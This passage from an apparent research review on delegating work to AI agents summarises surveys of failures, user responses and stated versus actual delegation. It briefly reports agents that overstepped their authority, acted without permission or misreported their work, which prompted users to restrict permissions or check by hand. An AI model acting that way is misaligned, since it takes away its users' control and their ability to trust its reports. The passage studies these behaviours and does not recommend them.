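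Mittal and colleagues sorted the longer-term changes that people made after experiencing a failure. The most common was rewriting the agent's instructions, which made up 36% of the changes they described. Users tended to restrict an agent's permissions after it overstepped its authority, and to check more by hand after it misreported its work. The categories did not include referring the problem to another person. Participants would apparently rather have an agent that asks for permission too often than one that asks too rarely. They rated needless requests for permission among the least serious failures, and acting without permission among those that were both serious and hard to notice.

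People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.6 points less serious, on a five-point scale, than people who could only imagine it, and were about 0.9 points more willing to delegate again. Familiarity may make failures less frightening, or the failures people had experienced may have been milder than the ones the others had just read about. Everyone in the survey also used agents often, so it probably missed people who had stopped using them for good after a failure.

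### How far wishes match behaviour

*Future of Work with AI Agents* provides the only direct comparison between what workers want to automate and how much they use AI. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for 1.26% of recorded use of AI language models. If use were spread evenly over the 104 occupations, ten would account for nearly 10%. But some occupations employ far more people than others, and some employers don't provide the tools, so workers in those ten may be using AI as much as they can.

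In other data, people seem more willing to delegate in practice than in surveys. Mittal and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which users handed over a whole task in 27% of interactions in January 2025 and 39% in August. In Anthropic's later records, users approved nearly all of the actions they could have refused. Most of these users had chosen to use an agent, often for code, so they may always have been more willing to delegate than the average survey respondent.

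Hypothetical stakes probably account for some of the difference, since people in Hüholt and Szech's donation experiment were more willing to use the AI when real money was at stake. Surveys also rarely mention the time and effort it would take to keep the task. A finance manager may say she would never let an agent write to suppliers, then let it write forty letters when she is short of time at the end of the quarter.

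Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do somewhat more of that task than people who had not. Trying it may have reassured them, or they may have tried it because they were already willing to delegate.

Answers also go out of date as AI improves, because people judge the systems they know. Yet people might still want to stay involved when the systems are better. Wheeler and colleagues told people to assume that the AI could do the whole task, and the third study by Raveendhran and colleagues described an assistant that made no errors. People still chose not to delegate much of the work. Either they doubted the description or they had reasons unrelated to the AI's ability, and only reluctance based on doubt should fade as people see agents perform well.

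Workers may also have little say in how they work with AI. *From Tool to Agent* notes that preference surveys record what people want AI to do, but at work they have to follow arrangements someone else has set up. A manager who wants to approve every step cannot if her company has chosen software that approves most steps automatically.

A company could compare what a manager says she would delegate with what she actually delegates. It could list her next twenty tasks and ask which she would give to an agent, which she would give to her analyst and which she would keep. It could then record who did each task, how closely she checked the work and whether she took it to the controller.
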